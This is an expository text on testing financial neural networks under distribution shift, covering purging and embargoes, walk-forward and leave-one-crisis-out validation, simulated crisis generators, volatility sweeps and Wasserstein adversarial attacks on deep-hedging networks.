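Holding out a whole episode still lets information about test outcomes leak into training at the episode's edges, because forecast periods overlap. Suppose a network forecasts returns over the next 20 trading days, and the first test forecast is made on day 0. Its outcome covers days 1 to 20. The outcome of a training forecast made five days earlier covers days −4 to 15, so the two outcomes share 15 of their 20 days. If daily returns are independent, the correlation between the outcomes is 15/20 = 0.75.

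Purging means deleting the training examples whose outcomes overlap with those in the test set. Here, the tester deletes the forecasts made on the 19 days before day 0. The forecast made on day −20 can stay, because its outcome ends on day 0.

Li (2026), in *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, measured how much such overlap can matter, using 3,000 random, unpredictable daily returns. The inputs were moving averages of past returns, and the outcome was the sum of the next 20 returns. For each test day, the model found the training day with the most similar inputs and predicted that day's outcome. Li used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into fifths and tests on each in turn after training on the rest. When Li shuffled the days before dividing them, the predictions had a correlation of 0.32 with the outcomes, although the true correlation was zero. When each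 fifth was an unbroken block of days, the correlation was 0.004.

The good result for Li's unbroken blocks doesn't apply to short crashes, where purging matters much more. Each block had 600 days, and at most 38 of them had outcomes that overlapped with the training data. In a crash of 25 trading days with training data on both sides, all 25 days would have overlapping outcomes.

Days can resemble each other even when their outcomes don't overlap, because high volatility tends to last for weeks or months. An embargo widens the gap by removing more of the days next to the test set. Li recommends a total gap equal to the length of the outcome plus two or three times the period over which the dependence in the data fades. If the outcome lasts 20 days and the dependence halves every 15 days, the gap should be 50 to 65 days.

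Some researchers use shorter gaps. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* leaves at least 20 trading days between its training and test blocks, and *Learning Financial Networks with High-frequency Trade Data* (2022) removes five days around each test block. A five-day gap would be too short for the 20-day forecasts above.

An embargo matters most when some of the training data comes after the test set. If all of it comes before, a long gap can make the test unrealistic, because a bank pricing options in the first week of a crash would have the previous week's prices. The tester still has to purge training examples whose outcomes fall in the test period, since the bank would not yet know the outcome of a 20-day forecast made a week earlier.

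A tester can check for leaks by running the whole procedure on data with nothing to predict. *Model validation in machine learning* suggests shuffling the outcomes, after which the measured skill should disappear. But shuffling 20-day outcomes would also destroy the overlap between neighbouring days and hide the leak it causes. A better test shuffles the daily returns and then recalculates the inputs and outcomes from them.

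### Keeping a matched test set

Measuring the shift gap requires a matched test set to compare with the shifted one, so the tester also has to hold out some ordinary data from the training period. This data should be held out in purged blocks too, because the outcome windows of single days chosen at random would overlap with those of neighbouring training days. Many short blocks cover more varied conditions than a few long ones, but they use up more training data. With 20-day outcomes, ten separate blocks of 25 days remove 630 days from training, including the purged days on either side. Two blocks of 125 days provide the same 250 test days but remove only 326.

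The tester then scores the same trained network on both sets. If the crash came several years after most of the training data, some of the gap may come from the passage of time. Testing on a calm period after the training data ends helps separate the two effects. For example, a tester could end the training data in June 2019, test on the calm second half of that year, and then test on the 2020 crash. If the error is already high in late 2019, the crash isn't the only cause.

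### Testing forward in time

In walk-forward testing, the tester trains the network on past data, tests it on the next few months, then moves forward and repeats. The training data can come from an expanding window, which keeps all earlier data, or a rolling window, which keeps only the most recent part, such as the last three years. Both reproduce what a bank could have done at the time, as long as the tester also chooses the network's settings using only past data.

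The main drawback is that less data is left for training. Li proved that if all training data comes before the test data, the smallest training set and the test data can't add up to more than the whole history. So if the last half of the history is used for testing, the first network can train on at most the first half. If the history begins in 1996 and the first training window is 15 years long, the 2008 crash can't be used as a test.

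An expanding window keeps old crises in the training data, but also old relationships that may no longer hold. A rolling window adapts faster, but after a few quiet years it may contain no crisis.

*Empirical Models of the Time Evolution of SPX Option Prices* compares the two windows on about 7.4 million daily prices of S&P 500 puts (options to sell) from 1996 to 2022. Each network was small, with two hidden layers of four units, and was trained on at least three years of data and tested on the following six months. The table shows average percentage errors for puts with strikes below the index level, from networks whose inputs included both a GARCH volatility estimate and the Black–Scholes price based on it.

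| Test period | Window | Network, training data | Network, test data | Black–Scholes, test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2008 | Expanding | 38.7% | 30.7% | 51.4% |
| July–December 2008 | Rolling | 96.1% | 111.1% | 51.4% |
| January–June 2017 | Expanding | 36.4% | 42.1% | 90.1% |
| January–June 2017 | Rolling | 34.3% | 42.4% | 90.1% |
| January–June 2020 | Expanding | 35.4% | 39.0% | 74.6% |
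| January–June 2020 | Rolling | 26.7% | 30.3% | 74.6% |

With the expanding window, the network was more accurate than the Black–Scholes formula in both crises, and its error in late 2008 was lower than in the calm first half of 2017. Rare conditions don't always make a network fail. The window for 2008 went back to 1996, so it included the turbulence of 1998 and the fall in technology stocks after 2000. The network also had a volatility estimate that rose during the crisis.

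The rolling network did far worse in 2008. Its error on its own training data was already 96.1%, so most of the problem was a poor fit rather than the crisis. The three mostly calm years before the test don't explain the result on their own, because the rolling network for early 2020 had also trained on three mostly calm years and performed well.

Percentage errors also make crises look easier to price. Puts are cheap in calm markets, so a small dollar error is a large percentage of the price. A 40% error on a $1 put is 40 cents, while a 30% error on a $10 put is $3. The Black–Scholes error fell from 90.1% in early 2017 to 51.4% in late 2008, although the formula was the same. The results support the claim that the network beat the formula in these crises, but they do not show that it lost less money than in calm markets.

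A test can cover many periods but very few changes of regime. *Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* (Deep, Deep and Lamptey, 2025) tested a trading system on 100 US stocks over 34 periods. The system gained an average of 0.60% a quarter in the volatile years from 2020 to 2024 but lost money in the calmer years from 2015 to 2019. These results mainly compare two stretches of history. The overall return was also too small to rule out chance (p = 0.34).

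### Leaving out one crisis at a time

A tester can also train a network on everything except the 2008 crash and test it on that crash, then repeat the process for 2020 and every other crisis in the data. This method suits claims about how a network trained on several crises will handle a new one. For claims about a network that has never trained on a crisis, the tester has to leave all of them out of training at once.

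The drawback of leaving out one crisis at a time is that some of the training data comes from after the test period. Purging and an embargo remove the overlap between training and test data around the crash, but they can't remove the crash's lasting effect on prices. For example, crash protection through index options has cost more since the crash of 1987, so a network trained on later prices would have an advantage when tested on that year. Li therefore distinguishes between showing that a type of model can fit a past period, which this method can do, and showing that someone could have made money with it at the time, which it can't.

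The tester should report the result for each crisis separately, because an average over three or four crises has a wide margin of error. Those crises become less useful as a final test if the tester has already used them to choose between many networks.

### Testing on other assets

History has few crises but thousands of assets, so a tester might train a network on some assets and test it on others. This is a good test of whether the network can handle an unfamiliar asset, but a poor test of whether it can handle an unfamiliar crisis if the training and test dates overlap. A crash affects many assets at once, so the training data may already include the crash used in the test.

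Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, demonstrated this with the crash of 2020. They trained two versions of a forecasting network on seven stock indices and several hundred unrelated series, then tested both on the S&P 500, which neither had trained on. One version's index data ended in December 2019, and the other's continued through December 2020. Up to May 1, 2020, the average error was about 217 for the first version and 190 for the second. The version with later data was more accurate in eight of ten runs. For the rest of the test period the errors were almost equal, which suggests that the advantage came from training on the crash in the other indices.

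Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Portfolio Optimization Proxies under Label Scarcity and Regime Shifts*, tested networks that imitate a slower program for choosing portfolios. The training data came from 36 assets and ran until about 2024. In one test on the same assets from 2022 to 2026, the best network reached a Sharpe ratio of 2.44. Chattopadhyay states that this is not evidence of generalisation, since the network had trained on those assets over some of the same dates. It could have done well by remembering which assets had performed well.

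Another test used a different list of 36 assets, and the Sharpe ratio fell to 1.94. This is stronger evidence, but about 40% of the new list overlapped with the old one and the test covered the same period. In volatile periods the ratio was higher on the new list, at 3.56 compared with 1.49. Chattopadhyay attributes this to the new list's defensive funds, such as those for utilities and healthcare. If so, the improvement may be due to the assets rather than the network. A cleaner test would end training in 2021, use entirely different assets from 2022 onwards, and compare the network with a simple portfolio of the same assets.

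Testing a network on a different asset can be a severe test even without a crisis. In *Painting the market*, Backhouse, Li and colleagues (2025) trained networks to generate the next states of an order book, which lists all outstanding offers to buy and sell a stock. They trained one network on Alphabet and another on Intel, then tested both on Intel in the last two weeks of 2022. The Intel network performed poorly, and its generated prices tended to collapse to a single typical pattern. It still beat the Alphabet network on every measure under one of the two ways of scoring, and on most measures under the other. The Alphabet network had learned from a market that works differently. The smallest possible price step is large relative to Intel's share price, so Intel's price changes less often than Alphabet's.

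### Holding out the edge of the input range

Even without a crisis in the market history, a tester can train on the calmest 80% of days and test on the most volatile 20%. Physicists use similar tests. *Asymptotics-guided learning and symbolic regression for dispersive resonances* (2026) holds out cases with extreme parameter values, usually those in the top 20%, and uses a random 80–20 split as the control. *Robust extrapolation using physics-related activation functions in neural networks for nuclear masses* (2025) trains a network on 1,736 atomic nuclei and tests it on 377 from the outer edge of the known range and 435 from the interior.

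This kind of test is useful for finding extrapolation errors because the tester knows which input has left the training range. The tester also doesn't have to decide what counts as a crisis. But the edge of the data may be much milder than a real crash, so a network could pass the test and still make large errors in a crash. In the call example, suppose a network trains on volatilities from 0.1 to 0.26 and extrapolates in a straight line beyond that, starting from the correct price and slope at 0.26. For a strike of 130, its price is about 0.08 too low at a volatility of 0.3 and 2.95 too low at 0.6.

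Sorting days by volatility also scatters the held-out days among the training days, so the tester has to purge the training data around each one. Because the held-out days may come from otherwise normal markets, the test can miss a concept shift such as the forced selling of March 2020.

### Giving crisis days more weight

A tester can also shift a test set by changing how much each day counts, while keeping the same days. Suppose the set has 490 calm days and 10 crisis days, and the tester wants to estimate the average loss in a year when 30% of days are crisis days. Each crisis day gets a weight of 0.3/10 = 0.03, and each calm day gets 0.7/490, or about 0.0014. The estimate is the weighted average of the losses.

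The estimate now depends heavily on ten days. The effective sample size measures this loss of information. If the weights wᵢ add up to 1, it is

n = 1 / Σ wᵢ².

With equal weights, all 500 days count and n is 500. With the new weights,

n = 1 / (10 · 0.03² + 490 · 0.0014²) ≈ 1 / (0.009 + 0.001) = 100.

The weighted average is therefore about as precise as an ordinary average of 100 days, assuming that individual losses vary equally in both regimes. n falls to about 28 for a crisis share of 60%, and to 10 if only crisis days count. These figures are too high, because the formula treats the days as independent and the ten crisis days may all come from the same crash.

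Reweighting takes little compute, since the tester doesn't have to retrain the network, and it works well for checking how the average loss would change with a different mix of familiar conditions. But it can't create conditions that are missing from the test set, such as a volatility of 0.6 when no call in the set has a volatility above 0.3.

### The effect of the model's own trades

All these designs replay recorded prices, which don't respond to the network's trades. This matters little for a network that only values contracts, but a trading or hedging network would have changed the prices by trading. If a fund sells $100 million of shares and its own selling lowers the average price it gets by 1%, it loses $1 million that the replay leaves out.

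Testers can subtract an estimated trading cost, as Deep and colleagues did, but an estimate based on calm markets may be far too low in a crash. Chattopadhyay notes that the gap between buying and selling prices widened sharply in March 2020 and that some trading halted. Trading costs are higher still when many funds with similar models sell at once. Recorded prices reflect the sales made at the time, but not the extra sales the new network would have made.

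## Building shifted test sets by simulation

Recorded prices contain only a few crashes, and in each of them volatility, correlations and trading costs all changed together. With a simulator, the tester can draw as many crises as the test needs from a model of the market, called the generator. Because the tester chose the model, they know or can calculate the right answers, and they can change one factor while keeping the others fixed. A simulated market can also respond to the network's own trades, which a replay of recorded prices can't do.

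The drawback is that the generator may be a poor model of a crisis. If real crashes contain sudden jumps and the simulated ones don't, a network could pass every simulated test and still fail in the next crash.

Testers can create a shift by moving the generator's parameters beyond the training range or by switching to a different generator. In the call example, raising the volatility above 0.3 creates a covariate shift. Adding jumps to the stock price creates a concept shift, because the Black–Scholes formula no longer gives the right price.

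### Tests that stop at the edge of the training range

Many tests of pricing networks use only inputs from within the training range, so they don't measure extrapolation. *Pricing options and computing implied volatilities using neural networks* is an early example, with two test sets. The wide set covers the same ranges as the training data. The narrow set covers volatilities from 0.02 to 0.9 instead of 0.01 to 1, and stock prices from 0.5 to 1.5 times the strike instead of 0.4 to 1.6. The typical error was about 0.009% of the strike on the wide set and 0.008% on the narrow one, while the largest error fell from around 0.06% to below 0.04%. The network was slightly less accurate near the edges, and the paper sensibly recommends training on a wider range than the one needed in use.

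*Fast catastrophe bond valuation with neural-network surrogates* measures its network's errors in the outermost 5% at each end of every continuous input's range. The network is meant only for contracts inside its training region. The average error was largest at the ends of the maturity range, at 0.33% of the bond's face value, compared with 0.27% over the whole test set. With a different assumption about the size of insurance losses, the figures were 0.37% and 0.31%. The increases are small, but all the contracts were still inside the training region.

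The same paper ran one check outside the training range. The network had trained on 30 to 40 catastrophes a year, and the check covered 25 to 45. It also went beyond the training ranges for interest rates and for the total loss at which investors stop being paid. The network's price moved in the right direction at every step. This rules out some absurd prices but is weak evidence of accuracy. In the call example, a straight line also correctly rises with volatility, yet it can be far from the true price.

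Van den Berg (2026), in *Fast, Reliable, and Error-Bounded Option Pricing with Pretrained Neural Networks*, built a network for GJR-GARCH, a version of GARCH in which volatility rises more after a fall in price than after a gain. The paper does not certify the network's accuracy outside the sampled parameter range. Within that range, the network was least accurate for very short maturities and when volatility shocks faded slowly. Average errors were up to 1.7 times the noise in the simulated answers in the hardest regions, and 1.0 to 1.2 times elsewhere. In the worst 1% of cases in the hardest regions, errors reached about four to six times the noise. Adding an input that stretched out the region of slow-fading shocks roughly halved a smaller network's overall error, so a tester who finds a weak region may be able to fix it without more data.

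### A volatility sweep for the call network

A graded sweep moves a parameter beyond the training range in small steps and records the error at each one. This shows where the network starts to fail, whereas a single test at a volatility of 0.8 could show only that it fails.

Suppose the call network now takes maturity as a third input and was trained on maturities from three months to one year. Strikes still run from 80 to 120 and volatilities from 0.1 to 0.3. The tester decides in advance that an error above 0.50 is unacceptable, perhaps because an error that large would cost traders their usual profit on a call. The tester then picks three strikes and two maturities, raises the volatility from 0.3 to 0.8 in steps of 0.1, and subtracts the exact Black–Scholes price from the network's price at each point. The test starts at 0.3, the top of the training range, because an error that is already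 large there can't come from extrapolation.

The table shows the errors for a network that matches the true price and slope exactly at 0.3 and then continues in a straight line, as ReLU networks tend to do. A real network would also have other errors.

| Maturity | Strike | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 80 | −0.18 | −0.58 | −1.06 | −1.58 | −2.08 |
| One year | 100 | +0.02 | +0.07 | +0.18 | +0.34 | +0.56 |
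| One year | 120 | −0.15 | −0.48 | −0.87 | −1.26 | −1.62 |
| Three months | 80 | −0.19 | −0.69 | −1.37 | −2.17 | −3.05 |
| Three months | 100 | 0.00 | +0.01 | +0.02 | +0.04 | +0.07 |
| Three months | 120 | −0.21 | −0.73 | −1.43 | −2.23 | −3.09 |

Every contract is within the tolerance at 0.4. Smaller steps would show that the three-month call with a strike of 120 exceeds the tolerance at about 0.46, and the one-year at-the-money call at about 0.78. The three-month at-the-money call never exceeds it. An average over all six contracts would hide these differences.

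The three-month results also show that whether a test is shifted can depend on the choice of inputs. With interest at zero, the Black–Scholes price depends on volatility σ and maturity T only through the product σ√T. For a three-month call at a volatility of 0.6, this product is 0.6 · √0.25 = 0.3, the same as for a one-year call at a volatility of 0.3. With a strike of 120, both calls are worth 5.44. The network prices the one-year call correctly but prices the three-month call at 4.01, 26% too low. If the developer had supplied σ√T as a single input, the three-month call would have been inside the support.

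### Moving two parameters together

A crash changes several inputs at once. If a stock falls from 100 to about 86 and volatility doubles, a call with a strike of 120 is as far above the stock price, in percentage terms, as a strike of 140 was before the crash. The test set should combine both changes, because the errors from testing each one separately don't simply add up.

For the same one-year call, suppose the network extrapolates linearly in both strike and volatility from the corner of its training range, where the strike is 120 and the volatility is 0.3.

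| Strike | Volatility | Network price | True price | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 2.32 | −1.36 |
| 120 | 0.6 | 16.22 | 17.09 | −0.87 |
| 140 | 0.6 | 11.73 | 12.46 | −0.73 |

The two separate errors add up to −2.23, but the joint error is only −0.73. The network overestimates how much the call with a strike of 140 gains from the extra volatility, and this cancels part of the error from the strike. If the tester had run only the joint test, the network would have looked better than it is. In other cases the errors can reinforce each other. The tester should therefore move each parameter alone to find the cause of an error, and then move them together in combinations that a crash could produce.

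The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of parameters. Six parameters with five values each give 5⁶ = 15,625 points. This is no problem when a formula gives the answers, but it can be one when each answer needs its own simulation. The tester can then draw combinations that spread evenly over the space, as van den Berg did for the parameters of GJR-GARCH.

### Noise in the simulated answers

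Most models have no exact formula for the price, so the tester estimates it by Monte Carlo simulation. The estimate's standard error is the standard deviation of the payoff divided by √N, where N is the number of simulated paths.

This noise grows in a simulated crisis. For the one-year at-the-money call, the standard deviation of the payoff is about 13 at a volatility of 0.2 and 51 at 0.6. With 10,000 paths, the standard errors are 0.13 and 0.51. At the higher volatility, even a perfect network would often fall outside the tolerance of 0.50, and the tester might mistake the noise for a failure to extrapolate. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes about 70,000 paths at a volatility of 0.2 but just over a million at 0.6.

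Van den Berg's network predicts the whole distribution of returns, and the paper derives the smallest error that a test could measure for it. Suppose the true probability that the return falls below some level is q. The share of N simulated paths that fall below it has a variance of q(1 − q)/N. The average of q(1 − q) over all values of q between 0 and 1 is 1/6, so the typical error from noise alone is

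√(1/(6N)).

With ten million paths, the noise level is 0.000129, which serves as the attainable loss here. The best network's error on new parameters was 0.000138, only 7% higher, so a better network could have gained very little on this test.

### Changing the generator

In a generator test, the inputs can look completely ordinary while the right answers change. Suppose that a stock still has a volatility of 0.2, but part of it now comes from sudden falls of 20%, which happen once every two years on average. To keep the total at 0.2, the tester lowers the volatility of the ordinary movements to s = 0.123, because

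s² + 0.5 · (ln 0.8)² = 0.2².

Robert Merton's jump model gives the price of a one-year call as an average over the possible number of jumps n:

C = Σ P(n) · BS(Fₙ, K, s), where Fₙ = 100 · e^0.1 · 0.8ⁿ.

P(n) is the probability of n jumps, which is 61% for none, 30% for one and 8% for two. BS is the Black–Scholes price of an option on a stock that starts at Fₙ. The factor e^0.1 raises the stock price between jumps just enough to offset the average loss from the jumps.

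| Strike | Network price, trained without jumps | True price with jumps | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 21.19 | 21.50 | −0.31 |
| 100 | 7.97 | 7.59 | +0.38 |
| 120 | 2.15 | 1.30 | +0.85 |

At a strike of 120, the network's price is about 65% too high, although it has learned the Black–Scholes formula perfectly and every input is inside the support of the training data. The tester can build a series of increasingly shifted test sets by holding the total volatility at 0.2 and raising the share that comes from jumps. If the volatility rose as well, the tester couldn't tell whether an error came from the jumps or from extrapolation.

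Zhang and Lee (2026) ran a harder test with a jump model in *Neural Networks Learning the Radon–Nikodym Derivative*. They simulated price paths averaging one jump every two years, but took the option prices from a version of the model with two larger jumps a year. This imitates a market where traders pay extra for protection against crashes. Their network weights each path based on features such as its volatility and largest daily move, so that the weighted average payoffs match the known option prices. The reference method also reweights the paths to match those prices, but keeps the weights as close to equal as possible.

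In the strictest test, both methods received only the prices of calls with strikes at or below the stock price of 100. They then priced three-month calls with a strike of about 118. The network's prices were 27.7% too low on average over six training runs, and the reference method's were 9.4% too high. At a strike of about 111, the network's prices were 11.1% too low and the reference method's were 2.7% too high. When the reference method also received prices at the higher strikes, its error almost disappeared.

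Zhang and Lee explain that the prices at lower strikes are compatible with many different prices at higher strikes, so although the tester knows the right answer, no method could work it out for certain from the data provided. The test therefore causes part of the network's error, but the rest is a real weakness, since the reference method did better with the same option prices.

The ranking also changed with the generator. When volatility moved randomly and there were no jumps, the network's average error at the highest strike was +15.4%, compared with +106.2% for the reference method. But the network's error varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. The true price was only about 0.03, so the reference method's 106% error was only about three cents.

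Jumps cause a different problem for hedging networks, because the network cannot adjust its position during a jump. Suppose a bank sells the one-year at-the-money call at a volatility of 0.2 and holds 0.54 shares, the correct hedge under Black–Scholes. If the stock immediately jumps from 100 to 80, the shares lose 10.80 and the call becomes 6.78 cheaper to buy back, so the bank loses about 4.0. If the stock instead falls by 1 at a time and the bank adjusts its holding after each step, it loses only about 0.2.

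Baradel (2025), in *Constrained deep learning for pricing and hedging european options in incomplete markets*, tested this kind of change. A single network gives the option's price, and the slopes of that price determine how much of the stock and of one other option to hold. In the basic generator, volatility and its correlation with the stock price both vary randomly, but prices never jump. A network trained on these paths hedged very badly when jumps were frequent, averaging two per unit of time. A network trained with some jumps got only slightly worse. The failure was therefore not inevitable for this type of network, but the result does not show how the second network would perform under a kind of shock absent from both networks' training.

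### Stress-testing a trading network

Moret and Lillo (2026), in *Deep Learning of Robust Market Making under Regime-Switching Order Flow*, tested networks that act as market makers. A market maker continuously offers to buy at one price and to sell at a slightly higher one, and earns the difference. The danger is a long run of orders in one direction. If customers keep buying, the market maker keeps selling the asset as its price rises.

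The networks traded in a simulated order book, where their orders could change the market. Algorithm A trained in a calm market where the next market order (an order that trades immediately) was equally likely to be a buy or a sell. The test market switched between regimes that lasted 60 market orders on average, each with a different probability of a buy, from 0.20 to 0.80. Algorithm A repeatedly hit its limit of eight units bought or sold, and its average loss equaled 39% of what it had earned in the calm market.

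Algorithm B, which trained in the market with changing regimes, earned 37% of Algorithm A's calm-market profit in the same test. But it also had two new inputs, an estimate of the current direction of orders and a measure of how likely its own offers were to trade. Moret and Lillo tested these changes together, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the result came from the training data and how much from the inputs. A third network with the new inputs but only calm training data would help separate the two effects.

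They then raised the average length of a regime from 15 orders to 30, 60, 120 and 240. Algorithm A's average profit fell as regimes grew longer and was already negative at 60. The profit of a version trained with a heavier penalty for holding a large position fell less. Algorithm B stayed profitable at every length, although its profits fell somewhat in the longest regimes.

Two further tests changed the pattern of regimes. In one, the average regime length varied at random between 15 and 240 orders, and Algorithm B's average profit was 6.1% lower than at a fixed average of 60. In the other, each new regime also had an 85% chance of leaning in the same direction as the last. Pressure in one direction then lasted for an average of 1/0.15, or about 6.7, regimes instead of two, and Algorithm B's profit fell by 15.8%. The probability of a buy had the same distribution as before, so the additional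 loss came from how long the pressure lasted, not how strong it was.

Moret and Lillo also trained an Algorithm C, which started from Algorithm B and practised more often on the scenarios where it did worst. It earned about 14% more than Algorithm B in the test with random lengths and 17% more in the test with correlated directions. However, Algorithm C had trained on scenarios from the same two generators as these tests, so the test sets were shifted only for Algorithm B. To find out whether Algorithm C is more robust in general, a tester would need a generator that Algorithm C had not trained on.

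The regime tests all kept the probability of a buy between 0.20 and 0.80, so they don't show what would happen if 90% of orders were sales. The simulated traders also place orders at random instead of reacting strategically, and the profits leave out fees and the cost of closing the final position. In a real crash, other market makers might withdraw, and closing that position could be expensive.

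### Checking simulated crises against real ones

A tester can start by comparing simulated crises with past ones on a few statistics, such as the size of the largest daily moves, how long high volatility lasts, and how strongly volatility rises when prices fall. A generator that gets these badly wrong is unsuitable, but one that matches them may still be misleading.

Hashimoto, Ozaki and colleagues (2026) proved in *Rethinking Synthetic Scenario Realism* that, for any fixed list of statistics, two markets can agree on the whole list and still give some hedging strategy different average losses, unless every hedging strategy's loss can be written as a weighted sum of those statistics plus a constant. The stocks with and without jumps are a simple example. Both have a volatility of 0.2, but a sudden 20% fall in the stock with jumps costs the bank about 4.0, while a gradual fall in the stock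 without jumps costs about 0.2.

They therefore propose comparing the hedging losses directly. For a hedging strategy h, let R(h) be its risk in the real market, such as its average loss, and let S(h) be its risk in the simulated one. The compatibility gap Γ is the largest difference between the two over all the strategies that a network could learn:

Γ = max |R(h) − S(h)|.

If Γ is 0.3 and a network has an average loss of 1.2 in the simulated test, its real average loss is between 0.9 and 1.5. Hashimoto and colleagues also proved a limit on the harm from training in the simulator:

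R(trained strategy) − R(best strategy) ≤ learning error + 2Γ.

The learning error is how far the trained strategy falls short of the best one in the simulated market. The gap counts twice because the simulator can make the trained strategy look better than it is and the best strategy look worse. In experiments with real market data, generators with more realistic statistics did not consistently produce better hedges, and their ranking changed with the type of network and the option.

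Nobody can calculate Γ exactly, because the real distribution is unknown and a network could learn countless strategies. A tester can estimate it roughly by running a few simple strategies, such as no hedge, a Black–Scholes hedge adjusted daily and one adjusted weekly, on real and simulated crashes. If the losses differ a lot, the generator is unsuitable for testing hedges. If they are similar, another strategy's losses could still differ, and a handful of real crashes leaves a wide margin of error. The comparison is more convincing if the tester fits the generator to some crashes and checks it on another.

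Matching current option prices isn't enough either. Zhang and Lee used three methods to price an option whose strike would be the stock price in three months' time. All three used the same jump-model prices for ordinary three-month and six-month options. The network's price was 0.3% too high on average. The reference method's price was 24% too low, and a version that treated the two periods as independent was 117% too high. Ordinary option prices contain information about the stock price on each date, but not about how the stock prices on the two dates are related.

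Price paths built from past returns also may not be varied enough to match option prices. Zhang and Lee joined together ten-day blocks of US stock returns from 2010 to 2023, then reweighted the resulting paths to match S&P 500 option prices from 2025. For about one sixth of the sets of option prices, no reweighting could match them exactly, because traders were paying for outcomes that the paths did not cover well enough. For calls with strikes far above the index, both the network and the reference method were off by almost half the market price. To test a network on a crash worse than any in the data, the tester has to add larger moves to the generator and assume their size, which can't be checked against past crashes.

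## Searching for the small shift that does the most damage

A tester who shifts a test set by hand, for example by raising volatility or adding jumps, can miss the change that would hurt the network's performance most. Instead, the tester can limit how far the test data may move from the original and have an optimiser search within that limit for the data on which the network does worst. He, Sutter and Gonon (2025) used this method in *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* to attack hedging networks and then to train more robust ones.

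### Deep hedging and its loss

The networks they attacked follow the design in *Deep Hedging* (2018). A bank has sold a call that expires in 30 days. Each day, a small network takes the stock price and its current variance and outputs how much to hold of the stock and of a variance swap, a contract that gains value when the stock becomes more volatile. Each day has its own network, and training adjusts all of them together. The bank's final profit is

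PnL = p₀ + Σ hₜ · (Sₜ₊₁ − Sₜ) − Z,

where p₀ is the premium the bank received, hₜ is its holdings on day t, Sₜ is the prices on that day and Z is the option's payoff.

Training minimises the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average loss in the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%. If 1 − α is the fraction of outcomes that counts as worst, then

CVaR = min over ω of { ω + average of max(−PnL − ω, 0) / (1 − α) }.

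Suppose four paths lose 0, 1, 2 and 5, and the CVaR is the average loss over the worst half, which is 3.5. With ω = 2, the formula gives 2 + 0.75/0.5 = 3.5, and no other ω gives a lower value. The formula turns the CVaR into an average over paths, so a computer can calculate how the loss responds to each price on each path, which the attack relies on.

He and colleagues set the premium to zero, so a hedging loss of 1.93 is the premium the bank would have to charge to bring its CVaR down to zero. The price paths came from the Heston model, a standard model in which the variance moves randomly around a long-run level.

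### Measuring the distance between two sets of paths

The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average movement that turns one distribution into another. For two sets of N price paths, pair each path X in the first set with a path X̂ in the second, and let d be the largest gap between the two on any day. The distance is then

W = min over pairings of [ (1/N) · Σ d(Xₙ, X̂ₙ)ᵖ ]^(1/p).

A higher p makes large gaps count more. With four paths and p = 2, moving every path by 0.1 gives a distance of 0.1, and so does moving only one path by 0.2.

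The worst-case test distribution η solves

max E_η[ℓ(θ; X)] over all η with W(μ, η) ≤ δ,

where μ is the original distribution, θ is the network's fixed weights, ℓ is the hedging loss and δ is the budget. The answer depends on the network, so two networks with the same budget face different test sets. Searching every possible distribution is impractical, so He and colleagues only move the existing paths. They prove that for small budgets this hardly weakens the attack, because the difference shrinks faster than δ.

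In *Deep Hedging*, the stock starts at 100 with a volatility of about 0.2, which also fits the price movements that He and colleagues report. A typical daily move is then about 1, so a budget of 0.1 is about a tenth of an ordinary day's move. If volatility rises to 0.6 in a crisis, the standard deviation of the price after 30 days rises from about 5.7 to 17.2, which puts the crisis distribution at least 11.5 from the ordinary one. At budgets of 0.5 or less, the attack therefore finds weaknesses close to ordinary conditions rather than simulating a crash.

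### How the attack works

This kind of attack began with images, where changes too small to notice can make a network misclassify a picture. The early attacks limited how much each image could change. Bai, He and colleagues, in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, instead limited how much the whole distribution of images could change, and He and colleagues adapted that approach to price paths.

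The attack calculates the gradient of the loss with respect to every price on every path. Changing a price affects the network's input, the gains on its holdings and sometimes the payoff, and the gradient combines all three effects. The attack then raises prices whose gradient is positive and lowers those whose gradient is negative. It moves all the prices on a path by the same amount, because the distance depends only on the largest gap.

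Next, the attack divides the budget among the paths. Let Gₙ be the sum of the absolute gradients on path n. With p = 2, the path moves by

δ · Gₙ / √((1/N) · Σ Gₙ²).

For two paths with G = 1 and G = 3 and a budget of 0.1, the attack moves the first by 0.045 and the second by 0.134, which raises the average loss by about 0.224. Moving both by 0.1 would use the same budget but raise the loss by only 0.2. With CVaR as the loss, a path outside the worst outcomes has a gradient of zero, so at first the attack uses the whole budget on paths that are already among the worst.

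The gradients change as the prices move, so the attack takes 20 steps of size δ/5 and recalculates the gradients each time. These steps could add up to four times the budget δ, so the attack is supposed to project the paths back after each step, which means shrinking all the moves by the same factor if they exceed the budget.

He and colleagues print this factor as max(1, δ/D), where D is the current distance from the original paths. This appears to be a mistake. If the limit δ is 0.1 and the paths have moved by 0.2, the printed factor is max(1, 0.5) = 1, which leaves them outside the limit. If they have moved by 0.05, the factor is 2, which doubles the moves. The correct factor is min(1, δ/D), which gives 0.5 in the first case and 1 in the second.

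If the code contains the error too, the first step would grow from δ/5 to δ, and the other 19 steps could add δ/5 each, for a total of up to 4.8 times the stated budget. The code is public, so a tester can check it before relying on the budgets.

### The damage and the repair

For a network trained in the ordinary way on 100,000 paths, a budget of 0.01 raised the hedging loss only from 1.93 to 1.96. A budget of 0.1 raised it to 2.45, so the bank would have to charge 27% more for the same option. At 0.5 the loss reached 8.07, more than four times the original.

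Adversarial training alternates between attacking the current network and adjusting its weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed paths, sometimes together with the original ones. Training this way took about ten hours on 100,000 Heston paths, roughly ten times as long as ordinary training. The table shows hedging losses for three networks, each under an attack designed for it. The ordinary network's figures come from a separate experiment, so small differences between columns mean little.

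| Attack budget | Ordinary training | Trained against a budget of 0.01 | Trained against a budget of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.93 | 1.92 | 1.98 |
| 0.05 | 2.14 | 2.11 | 2.11 |
| 0.1 | 2.45 | 2.37 | 2.25 |
| 0.3 | 4.58 | 4.16 | 3.12 |
| 0.5 | 8.07 | 7.14 | 4.32 |

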